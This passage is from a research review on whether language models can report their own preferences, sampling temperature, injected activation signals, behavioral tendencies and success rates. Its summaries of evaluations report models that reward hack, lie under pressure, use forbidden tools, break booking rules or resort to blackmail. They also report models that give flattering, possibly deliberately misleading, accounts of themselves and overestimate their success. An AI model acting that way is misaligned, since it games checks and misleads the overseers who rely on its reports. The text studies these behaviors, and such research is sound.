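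Bostock offered a "wild guess" that systems which explicitly model the world would be less biased by default. Bostock named DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and practises inside those predictions. The robot results suggest that an explicit world model is not enough on its own. However, the robot models learned largely from demonstrations, while DreamerV3 learns from its own trial and error, so its training includes more failures.

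### How to test the explanation

Bostock did not test the proposed cause. A direct test would repeat the fine-tuning with maintenance data in which all eight outcomes are equally common, and keep everything else the same. If the bias comes from seeing too many rewarded values, the self-estimates of Op should rise towards the measured values.

Balancing the outcomes might still not be enough. When a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on two rewarded values, each rewarded value appears about 27 times as often as each unrewarded one, so the experimenter would have to repeat the few failures many times. Those failures would come from histories that the model handles badly, and it could learn to recognize those histories without learning which choices lead to failure. The robot model similarly gained little from extra copies of its old failures.

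A third version of the maintenance training would append random numbers to the histories and use the rule to compute what follows. This is easy in Bostock's setup, because the rule gives the result of any choice, and it would show the models many choices they would not make. If balanced outcomes eliminate the gap, Bostock's explanation is probably right. If only random choices eliminate it, the models lacked experience with other choices. If neither does, forgetting or limited ability becomes a more likely explanation.

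The experimenter could also give a fine-tuned model's choices to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning, and compute the estimate from the copy's predictions. An accurate estimate would mean the error arose during fine-tuning. If the copy's estimate were also too low, the maintenance data could not be the only cause.

### Prospects for larger models

The evidence on self-estimates comes from one author's experiment with models of at most 402,000 parameters. No one appears to have published a replication or an extension to larger models, and an October 2025 copy of Bostock's series contains no follow-up.

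The method would work on a language model only if the model still predicted well after fine-tuning, and there is evidence that fine-tuning makes predictions worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. The fine-tuned versions were worse at predicting text, even text from conversations with chat assistants, and further training on the same kinds of text did not bring them level with the original models. This is a problem for self-estimates because a chatbot's effect on a user depends on what the user does next, so the chatbot has to predict text it did not write.

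The fine-tuned models were better at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave their most likely next word fragment an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. A language model might therefore be confident in predicting its own answer but poor at predicting the response to it.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that combines acting and predicting in a way that resembles maintenance training. Each model, ranging from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, was trained both to carry out tasks and to predict what its environment would return after each action. The prediction training used the attempts the agents were already making at the tasks. For the smallest model, adding it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised success on a set of simulated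 household tasks from 70.0 to 77.9 percent.

These results concern success at tasks, so they don't show whether the agents could estimate their own optimization. Some features of the method might help with that. Lu and colleagues train predictions only on the actions the model was least certain about, which should expose it to more varied choices. They also reduce the weight of prediction training as success rises, so an agent that nearly always succeeds gets little training in predicting its own successes.

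The training formula that Lu and colleagues use might also hurt the model's predictions. It gives little weight to very surprising text so that unpredictable details such as product codes don't dominate the training. If the model gives a word fragment a probability of 1 percent and it then appears, the correction is about a hundredth of the usual size. A rare failure can be just as surprising as a product code, and a model that learns little from rare failures may keep expecting success after actions that would not produce it.

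## Setting a known strength inside a model and asking the model to report it

Bostock's transformers could not answer questions, so their estimates had to come from their predictions. Language models can be asked directly, and experimenters can check the answers by setting the true value themselves. They can train a model to weigh price twice as heavily as comfort, change how random its word choices are, or add a signal of known size to its internal activity, and then ask the model what they set. Some models can report the relative strength of their preferences with moderate accuracy. The evidence on other strengths is weaker, and none of the strengths tested so far is an effect on the world.

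### Tendencies taught by example

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that demonstrated a behavior without naming it. Some models learned to prefer a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward, to a smaller guaranteed payment. The models could then describe their own attitude to risk in separate conversations that contained no examples.

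In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated this experiment and two others from the original work. In one, models learned to write insecure code. In the other, they learned to play a game in which the model tries to make another player say a word such as "ring" without saying it first or revealing the aim. Some questions required a number, such as a risk rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). Even when training could make only a very simple adjustment to one layer of the network, Bozoukov and colleagues classified 100 percent of the answers about risk as self-aware, compared with 85 percent for insecure code and 66 and 56 percent for two target words in the game.

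These scores don't show whether a model can report how strong a tendency is, because each model learned only one version of it. To test this, researchers could train separate models to accept the gamble 60, 75 and 90 percent of the time, then check whether the models' ratings rose in the same order.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) came closer to such a test in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, training that can make a model broadly harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. The 15 included both nearly harmless original models and badly damaged ones, so self-ratings that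 only distinguished these groups would still produce much of the correlation.

The self-ratings were less reliable after the repair. For the models trained on trivia, average measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The models seem to have overstated their recovery. But the harmfulness score was based on the worst of ten answers to each prompt, and the self-rating covered the model's character in general, so the two scales may not match.

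A model can describe its behavior accurately without inspecting it. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations (the values that pass between its layers). A vector optimized to reproduce the trained behavior gave nearly the same shares of self-aware answers as fine-tuning. The vector may have pushed the model towards the idea of risk, so that it chose gambles and also answered "risk" when asked about its preference, without examining its own choices.

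The vectors for risk and insecure code also pointed in nearly unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the vector from one setting to the other, only 10 to 22 percent of the answers counted as self-aware. This suggests that the training did not activate a general capacity for self-knowledge, so a model's accuracy about one trait is a poor reason to trust its report about another.

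### Preferences with exact weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the trained quantity numerical. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two items of the same kind, such as two condos or two refrigerators. Every item had five attributes. Each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute and chose the item with the higher weighted total.

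Suppose Macbeth is shopping for a condo and gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and distance from the station a weight of −40. On a scale from 0 to 1, one condo scores 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.2 for distance. Its total is 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.2, or 32. Another scores 0.7 for ceiling height and 0.9 for distance, for a total of 20. Macbeth chooses the first condo, although its ceilings are lower.

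Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then gave each model new pairs of items and used its choices to calculate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Its earlier choices were not in these conversations, so it could not work out the answer by reading them.

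The table shows the correlations. In the rows on ordinary preferences, the models chose for new characters who had not appeared in training.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model's choices and weights the experimenters set | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Model's reports and weights in its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and weights in the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
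| Model's reports and weights in its choices, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports of ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports of ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' near-zero correlations rule out common sense as the main explanation. Most people like high ceilings, but a random character is as likely to dislike them as to like them, so guessing from general knowledge would work badly. The trained models' reports contained information about the weights, but a correlation of 0.54 means that they accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation. Even perfect reports would correlate somewhat below 1, because the experimenters had to estimate each character's learned weights from 50 choices.

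To find out whether practice helps, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to give the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to about 0.75, close to 0.80, the best result for people reporting the weights behind their own choices. The models could not have learned the random weights of the test characters from these examples. They might have gained better access to what they had already learned, or only learned to use the scale properly, for example by giving more negative numbers.

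The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had instilled, such as a model's own idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would like. This matters because developers usually want to know about preferences they did not set. But common sense can help a model much more with these reports. If a model assumes that a poor man wants cheap cereal, it will choose cheap cereal and report a high weight on price. An outside observer could make the same guess.

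Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning the models on choices might, as a side effect, have taught them to state the right weights without examining how they choose.

### Whether a choice and a report share a cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internal workings they could examine. They looked for a way to distinguish reports that come from the preference itself from reports that are correct for another reason. For example, someone might correctly say that she dislikes loud restaurants by repeating what her friends tell her, without consulting her own feelings.

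The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could report its preferences. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training contained no examples of reports. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so a model that chooses well can still misreport even the direction of its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain the negative correlation.

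The difference seems to come from where a model stores its preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adjustments layer by layer, the later version of the large model lost its preferences five to six layers earlier than the version that reported badly. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. In another experiment that supports this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported much more accurately when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

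Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether choices and reports depended on the same parts of the network. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences and chose well. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained adjustment contributed to its choices and, separately, to its reports. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, the two patterns averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

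They checked these estimates by switching off most of the adjustment. When they kept only the parts most important for one task, inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the adjustment's effect on the other task. This is good evidence that the same trained parts affected both the choices and the reports in the accurate group.

The test can't yet certify an individual model. Scores in the accurate group had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they followed a bell curve, about one accurate reporter in six would score below the inaccurate group's average. Atkinson and colleagues point out that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", giving true answers through an unrelated process. All the accurate reporters were also built from the later version of the large model and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the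 groups differed in how long the underlying model had trained as well as in their reports.

This work measures relative weights better than overall strength. Atkinson and colleagues rescaled each set of weights so that the largest was 100. Suppose two models both weigh price twice as heavily as noise, but one chooses the better item 99 percent of the time and the other only 60 percent. After rescaling, both have weights of 100 and 50. Even a perfect report of those weights would not show which model pursues its preference more consistently, and that consistency is closer to optimization power than the relative weights are.

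### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature directly controls this kind of consistency. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment, and the temperature determines how strongly its choices concentrate on the most probable ones. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses according to the probabilities it computed. At another temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

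Suppose a model has two options and gives one of them a probability of 80 percent.

| Temperature | Preferred option | Other option | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.64 |

The model's preference is the same in every row, but lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 narrows its outputs by 0.28 nats. An accurate report of its temperature would therefore give some information about how strongly the model narrows its outputs, but not about the effects of those outputs.

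Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that such a report can be a minimal form of introspection. They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They contrast two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants, then described its creative process and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It could not have done so, and they conclude that it was imitating the way people talk about writing.

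In the other example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and judged the temperature low. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and judged the temperature high. The temperature had affected the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from the sentence, so the report had the required kind of cause. Comșa and Shanahan use these cases to clarify a concept and say that the model's judgments are not always accurate.

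Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused her report, but she has not introspected. Song and colleagues require privileged access, which means that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

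In an experiment from the same paper, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the temperature was. In a second study, which used only low and high temperatures, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same request and sentence.

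Chance-level accuracy is a problem under either definition, since Comșa and Shanahan also require the report to be accurate. The wording of the requests makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. Two thirds of the requests asked for a factual or a crazy sentence, which almost determined the answer. If the models had been right 80 percent of the time on neutral requests and half the time on the rest, they would have scored only 60 percent overall. The requests could therefore have hidden a weak ability to judge temperature, but probably not a strong one.

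A single sentence also gives limited evidence about the temperature. In the example with two options, the preferred option is only 1.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 as at 2, though ten preferred choices in a row are about 31 times as likely. These figures depend on the model favoring the option 80 to 20. If it had favored the option 99 to 1, ten preferred choices in a row would be only 2.6 times as likely at the lower temperature. A model with access to its own probabilities should therefore be able to judge its temperature better than an outside reader, but Song and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage.

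Models may be able to learn this kind of access. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report quantities describing their own internal processing, including the entropy, in bits, of their predictions at a given word. The correct answers changed as the models learned, so Geiping recomputed them throughout training to keep the models from learning to describe an earlier version of themselves. The training worked for most of the quantities, including entropy.

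Geiping trained models that send each word fragment to a few of many specialized subnetworks, giving some more weight than others. The models could learn to name the subnetwork with the most weight, but apparently not to report how much weight it received. A model that can identify its leading option may therefore not be able to report how far ahead that option is.

### Signals added to a model's activations

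Experimenters can also set a strength without training, by adding a vector to a model's activations while it answers. Lindsey (2026) calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector that represents "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations after similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject thoughts into its network, added the vector at a chosen strength, and asked the model whether it detected anything.

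Lindsey proposes four criteria for a report to show introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to meets the first criterion but not the second. The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Gemini's judgments of its temperature would fail this third criterion, because they relied on the sentence about elephants.

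The last criterion is that the model must represent being in the state before it reports it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that word has become likely. Asking whether it detects an injected thought makes this less likely, because the experimenter did not inject the words "yes, I detect one". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have shown that the model has such a representation.

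Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the detection before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. This model's reports of an injection were therefore strong evidence that one had occurred, but its failure to report one was very weak evidence that none had.

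The model did best at injection strengths of 2 and 4. At lower strengths, it typically reported nothing. At higher strengths, the concept took over the answer. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, the text often became garbled. Someone who judged an injection's strength by whether the model noticed it would therefore confuse very weak injections with very strong ones.

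An injection could also affect a model's answer even when the model denied detecting it. With "ocean" injected, Claude said it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

### From noticing a signal to grading it

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, could compare the strengths of two injections. The model did so far above chance, and it could also identify which of ten sentences an injection had altered. It could do both only when the injection was in an early layer, which leaves later layers to process its effects.

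Correctly choosing the stronger of two signals shows that a model has information about their order, but not that it can put a number on them. Suppose the true strengths are 2 and 4. The model can choose the second whether it registers them as 1 and 10 or as 3.0 and 3.1. To report a size, it would also need a stable scale, so that it gives the same signal about the same number in different conversations.

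Hahami and colleagues also found a serious flaw in asking a model only whether an injection took place. Injections shifted the model's answers towards "yes" in general, and this shift fully explained its apparent success at detection. An injection that makes a model more likely to say yes to "Did you detect an injection?" may also make it more likely to say yes to "Can fish ride bicycles?" Asking the model to compare two injections avoids this problem, because "yes" is not one of the possible answers.

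Lindsey had checked for the same bias by injecting concepts while Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it would normally say no. The injections did not make it say yes more often. The flaw that Hahami and colleagues found in Llama therefore doesn't explain Lindsey's results with Claude, but it does show that researchers need to check each model separately.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the injected concept. When the models guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things such as "apple". The models also needed fewer word fragments to detect an injection than to name the right concept, and their wrong guesses came earlier than their right ones.

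This is a bigger problem for the claim that models can read their own thoughts than for the claim that they can sense a strength, because a model might register the size of a disturbance but not its content. However, a developer could not learn from such a general signal what the model was steering towards.

Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting tampering amounts to introspection. They argue that a model can pass some of the tests using only cues in the input or general anomaly detection. A model asked to report a signal's strength might similarly measure how unusual the signal is rather than how large it is. It might then give a low rating to a strong preference that training has made routine.

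Others regard anomaly detection as part of introspection rather than an alternative to it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes it as a possible first stage, after which the model must still locate the disturbance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how injected concepts activate signals in early layers, which suppress later signals that would otherwise produce the default answer "no". Removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests made models substantially better at detection, so a success rate like Lindsey's 20 percent may understate what a model could report. The same paper calls concept injection highly artificial and leaves open whether this mechanism supports any other kind of self-report.

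A model may need little self-inspection to report accurately if the experimenter leaves an obvious trace. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a signal into the activations of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a linear probe, a simple external classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations. When they injected a signal four times as large as a typical activation at layer 0, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. When they injected the same signal at layer 6, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent, still well above the 11.1 percent expected by chance.

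The trace was present long before the model could report it. Early in the model's training, the probe reached 98.3 percent while the model's answers were still at chance. The probe reached 37.2 percent even in a network with random weights. Success at this task may therefore show only that a model has learned to read one very accessible signal. The preferences behind an ordinary decision may be much harder to read, because they have not been amplified to several times the size of the signals around them.

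### From an internal strength to an effect on outcomes

Even if a model could report its preferences perfectly, its report would not reveal its optimization power (Op) or its impact (Imp), which also depend on the baseline and on how the world responds. The table shows what buyers choose with and without advice from a model that recommends the quieter of two apartments 90 percent of the time.

| Buyers who choose the quieter apartment without advice | How often buyers follow the advice | Buyers who choose the quieter apartment with advice | Op (nats) | Imp (nats) |
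|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | One time in five, otherwise choosing as before | 58% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% | Always | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Always | 90% | 0 | 1.76 |

The model has the same preference in every row and could truthfully give the same report, but its impact ranges from 0 to 1.76 nats. To estimate its impact, it would also need information about how buyers respond to advice and what they would choose alone, and fine-tuning on choices provides neither.

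Temperature is an equally poor measure of a model's effect on outcomes. At a high temperature, a chatbot might phrase its advice to accept a job in a hundred different ways, but the outcome would be the same if the person accepted every time. At a low temperature, the chatbot might always give the same advice, and outcomes could still vary because different people react to it differently.

The size of an injected signal is even less closely related to the model's impact on others. A small injection may leave the answer unchanged, and a very large one may turn it into nonsense that nobody acts on. A model that correctly reported the size would be describing the experimenter's intervention rather than its own effect on other people.

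The word game that Bozoukov and colleagues used comes closest to a test of impact, because the model learns to steer what another person says. Suppose 5 percent of players would say "ring" when talking to an ordinary chatbot, and 60 percent say it when talking to the trained model. If the only outcome that counts is whether a player says the word, the trained model has an Imp of 1.14 nats. Its Op is −0.47, because it has made that outcome harder to predict. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their models which word they wanted the player to say. To report its impact, a model would also have to say how often players say the word and how often they would have said it anyway.

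## Asking models to predict what they will do and how often they will succeed

Developers often want to know about behavior that nobody specified, such as how often a model will give in to a user or finish a task. Experimenters can check a model's prediction by running the model many times and counting how often the behavior occurs. In these tests, a model's description of its own behavior usually fits other models about equally well, and its predicted success rate is usually too high. A model that overestimates its success rate will overestimate its optimization power (Op), unless it also misjudges what would have happened without its involvement.

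### Self-descriptions that fit other models equally well

Blandfort and Pawar compared predicted and measured rates in nine evaluations. These covered discrimination between applicants, giving in to pushback, exam accuracy, reward hacking, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's booking rules, transferring the airline's customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. In the reward hacking evaluation, a model takes an exam that shows the points for each option and gives the most points to an option the model believes is wrong. The measured rate is how often the model chooses that option in each subject.

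Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models, as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's measured behavior, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
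| The model, asked about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
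| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.04 means that asking a model about itself gave almost no information. Showing it the exact items raised the correlation to 0.24. The increase could come from self-knowledge, since a model that reads a question may be able to predict how it would respond. It could also come from general knowledge. For example, if all models gave in to pushback more often on ethics questions than on algebra questions, a model could use that pattern to make its predictions.

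The generic-subject control distinguishes between these explanations. When the question was about AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28, which is not significantly different from 0.24.

Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers correlated about as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27). This gives little sign that models answer the general question by imagining their own response, as people often do when asked how others would react. If they did, their answers to both questions would rest on self-knowledge and should fit their own behavior better than that of other models. Comparing these two correlations is also fairer than using the 0.35 in the table, because an average of several models' answers contains less random error than one model's answer.

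These results mean little where models hardly differ. The same exam subjects are hard for most models, and only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to a model. But on the airline rules, where nearly all the variation was specific to a model, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.01. Even there, the models may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast, so the clearest evidence comes from evaluations with a single question and answer.

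For reward hacking, self-reports correlated with the measured rates at 0.02, while the average behavior of other models correlated at 0.89. A developer who wants to know in which subjects a model will reward hack would learn far more by measuring other models than by asking the model itself. Admitting to reward hacking afterwards is a different task, since the model can then look back at what it did.

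The models' predictions contained a little information that other models' behavior did not. With the exact items, the correlation after accounting for other models' behavior was 0.12, and it came mainly from the evaluations of discrimination and pushback. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this correlation may reflect a good reading of the items rather than self-knowledge. The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

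### What changes when the question is about "you"

Models consistently give more flattering answers when asked about themselves. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. In the exam, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever they were asked about themselves.

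In a follow-up with the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar changed only whom the question was about. When they asked what "you" would do, 72 percent of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when they asked about a typical AI assistant. The models tended to answer the question about themselves with a policy, such as "I would not", and the question about others with an estimate of frequency.

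The models might have known the true rates and withheld them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviors and asked only how many of them it would engage in. The difference between its answers with and without the sensitive behavior on the list gives an estimate of that behavior's rate, without the model having to report it directly. These estimates had zero correlation with measured behavior, so the technique did not uncover any hidden knowledge. However, Blandfort and Pawar say their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

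The flattering bias could distort reports of impact in either direction. A chatbot might overstate its influence on a customer when asked how much it helped them, and understate that influence when asked how much it manipulated them. Blandfort and Pawar did not test this, but a researcher could do so by asking about the same measured effect in both ways.

### Predicting a single response

Earlier evidence was more favorable to self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own responses. For example, they asked a model whether the next number it would write after "1, 4, 6" would be even or odd, then gave it the sequence in a separate conversation and checked. The model could not write out any reasoning before predicting.

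Without special training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new kinds of material rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o was the more capable model and had seen the same examples of that behavior.

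Binder and colleagues also trained a model further to change its behavior, without giving it any examples of predictions about the new behavior. Its predictions still shifted towards the new behavior, which is difficult to explain if the model had only memorized facts about its earlier behavior. However, training models to predict their own behavior did not help them predict properties of long outputs such as stories, or do better on related tests of self-awareness.

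A model may not need to introspect to predict its own behavior better than another model can. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models can differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, which may make one a poor predictor of the other. Lindsey describes a related finding that models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, so this alone could give it an advantage in self-prediction. Lindsey thinks that models do have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but that these experiments don't show any awareness of how they process information.

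Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with four models. They then asked whether a model that could predict its individual responses could also predict its general tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after training | Correlation of self-reports with general tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
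| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Every model became better at predicting single responses, but none became much better at describing its tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model already computes something about its response when it processes a prompt, and that training can teach it to report this. They suggest that the rate at which it behaves a certain way across many situations, however, may not exist anywhere in the model while it processes one prompt. Researchers could test this by looking for such rates in a model's activations.

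Optimization power also depends on many situations, because it measures how much outcomes vary across them. If the hypothesis is right, a model might be unable to state its Op directly but able to predict its response to each of 200 prompts. An experimenter could then compute a self-estimate from those predictions, if the model could also predict the outcome of each response.

### A broader test of self-prediction

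Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested nine kinds of prediction, including whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's answer and how often its output would have some feature. They scored each model only on how much it outperformed a simple predictor based only on the overall distribution of the model's behavior, and called this its skill. The comparison matters because a model whose answers change in 5 percent of cases can be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting "no change".

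The tested models had some skill at predicting their own behavior but made basic mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a math problem with 623. When the problem included a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten, yet both predicted that the statement would not change their answer. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92 percent chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but the true rate was 20 percent. It had relied on general programming knowledge, reasoning that the usual solution uses one of these functions, rather than on knowledge of its own habits.

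Zeng and colleagues then trained open models from three families with reinforcement learning, which raised average prediction skill in all three. Practice at one kind of prediction sometimes improved others. But a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama model could. With Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model had an advantage in predicting its own behavior in one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself.

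*Would this change your answer?*, the earlier test that found no advantage for self-prediction, also reports large gains from training.

The best recent evidence for privileged access comes from models' explanations of their behavior rather than their predictions of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation of a model's behavior helps other models predict what that model will do. Models' explanations of their own behavior were consistently more useful than explanations by outside models that saw only the inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. Some models might have gained an advantage from seeing their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, had an advantage too.

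This is compatible with the weak results for self-reported rates. A model might be able to identify which feature of a loan application affected its decision, but not report how often that feature affects its decisions overall. The test also doesn't show whether the advantage comes from introspection or from the similarity between a model and itself.

### Training that changes the behavior being predicted

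Training a model to report its behavior can also change that behavior, making the report out of date. Suppose a model agrees with users 80 percent of the time, and a developer trains it to report this figure. If the training also lowers the actual rate to 60 percent, the model will be reporting its old rate.

Blandfort and Pawar found this problem when they trained four models to predict their own tendency to say yes. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". All four models became better at predicting this difference, but the training also changed it, by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and by 4 or 5 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. An experimenter therefore has to measure the behavior again after training. If it has changed, further rounds of measurement and training might make the model's report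 match its behavior, though Blandfort and Pawar tested only one round.

The improvement was also narrow. Training on rates did not consistently help models predict their responses to exact test items, and there was no general improvement across evaluations. In the discrimination evaluation, self-reports became more accurate partly because the trained models had come to behave more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict.

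Zeng and colleagues had less trouble with such changes. They mostly used records of each model's behavior from before training, and updating the records during training made no significant difference. So the size of the problem probably depends on the model and how much training changes it.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to train an agent to estimate, at each step of a task, the probability that it will eventually succeed. The agent learns from the outcomes of attempts it already makes during reinforcement learning, so the records of its success should stay current without extra data collection. According to the paper, this training can make a weak agent's confidence a reliable early predictor of whether it will succeed.

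### Predictions of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Barkan and colleagues switched off any hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they later solved than to the tasks they failed. A model can separate the two groups perfectly and still be badly overconfident, for example if it predicts 95 percent for every task it solves and 90 percent for every task it fails.

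More capable models were not generally better at predicting their success. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and apparently better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

### Decisions after failure

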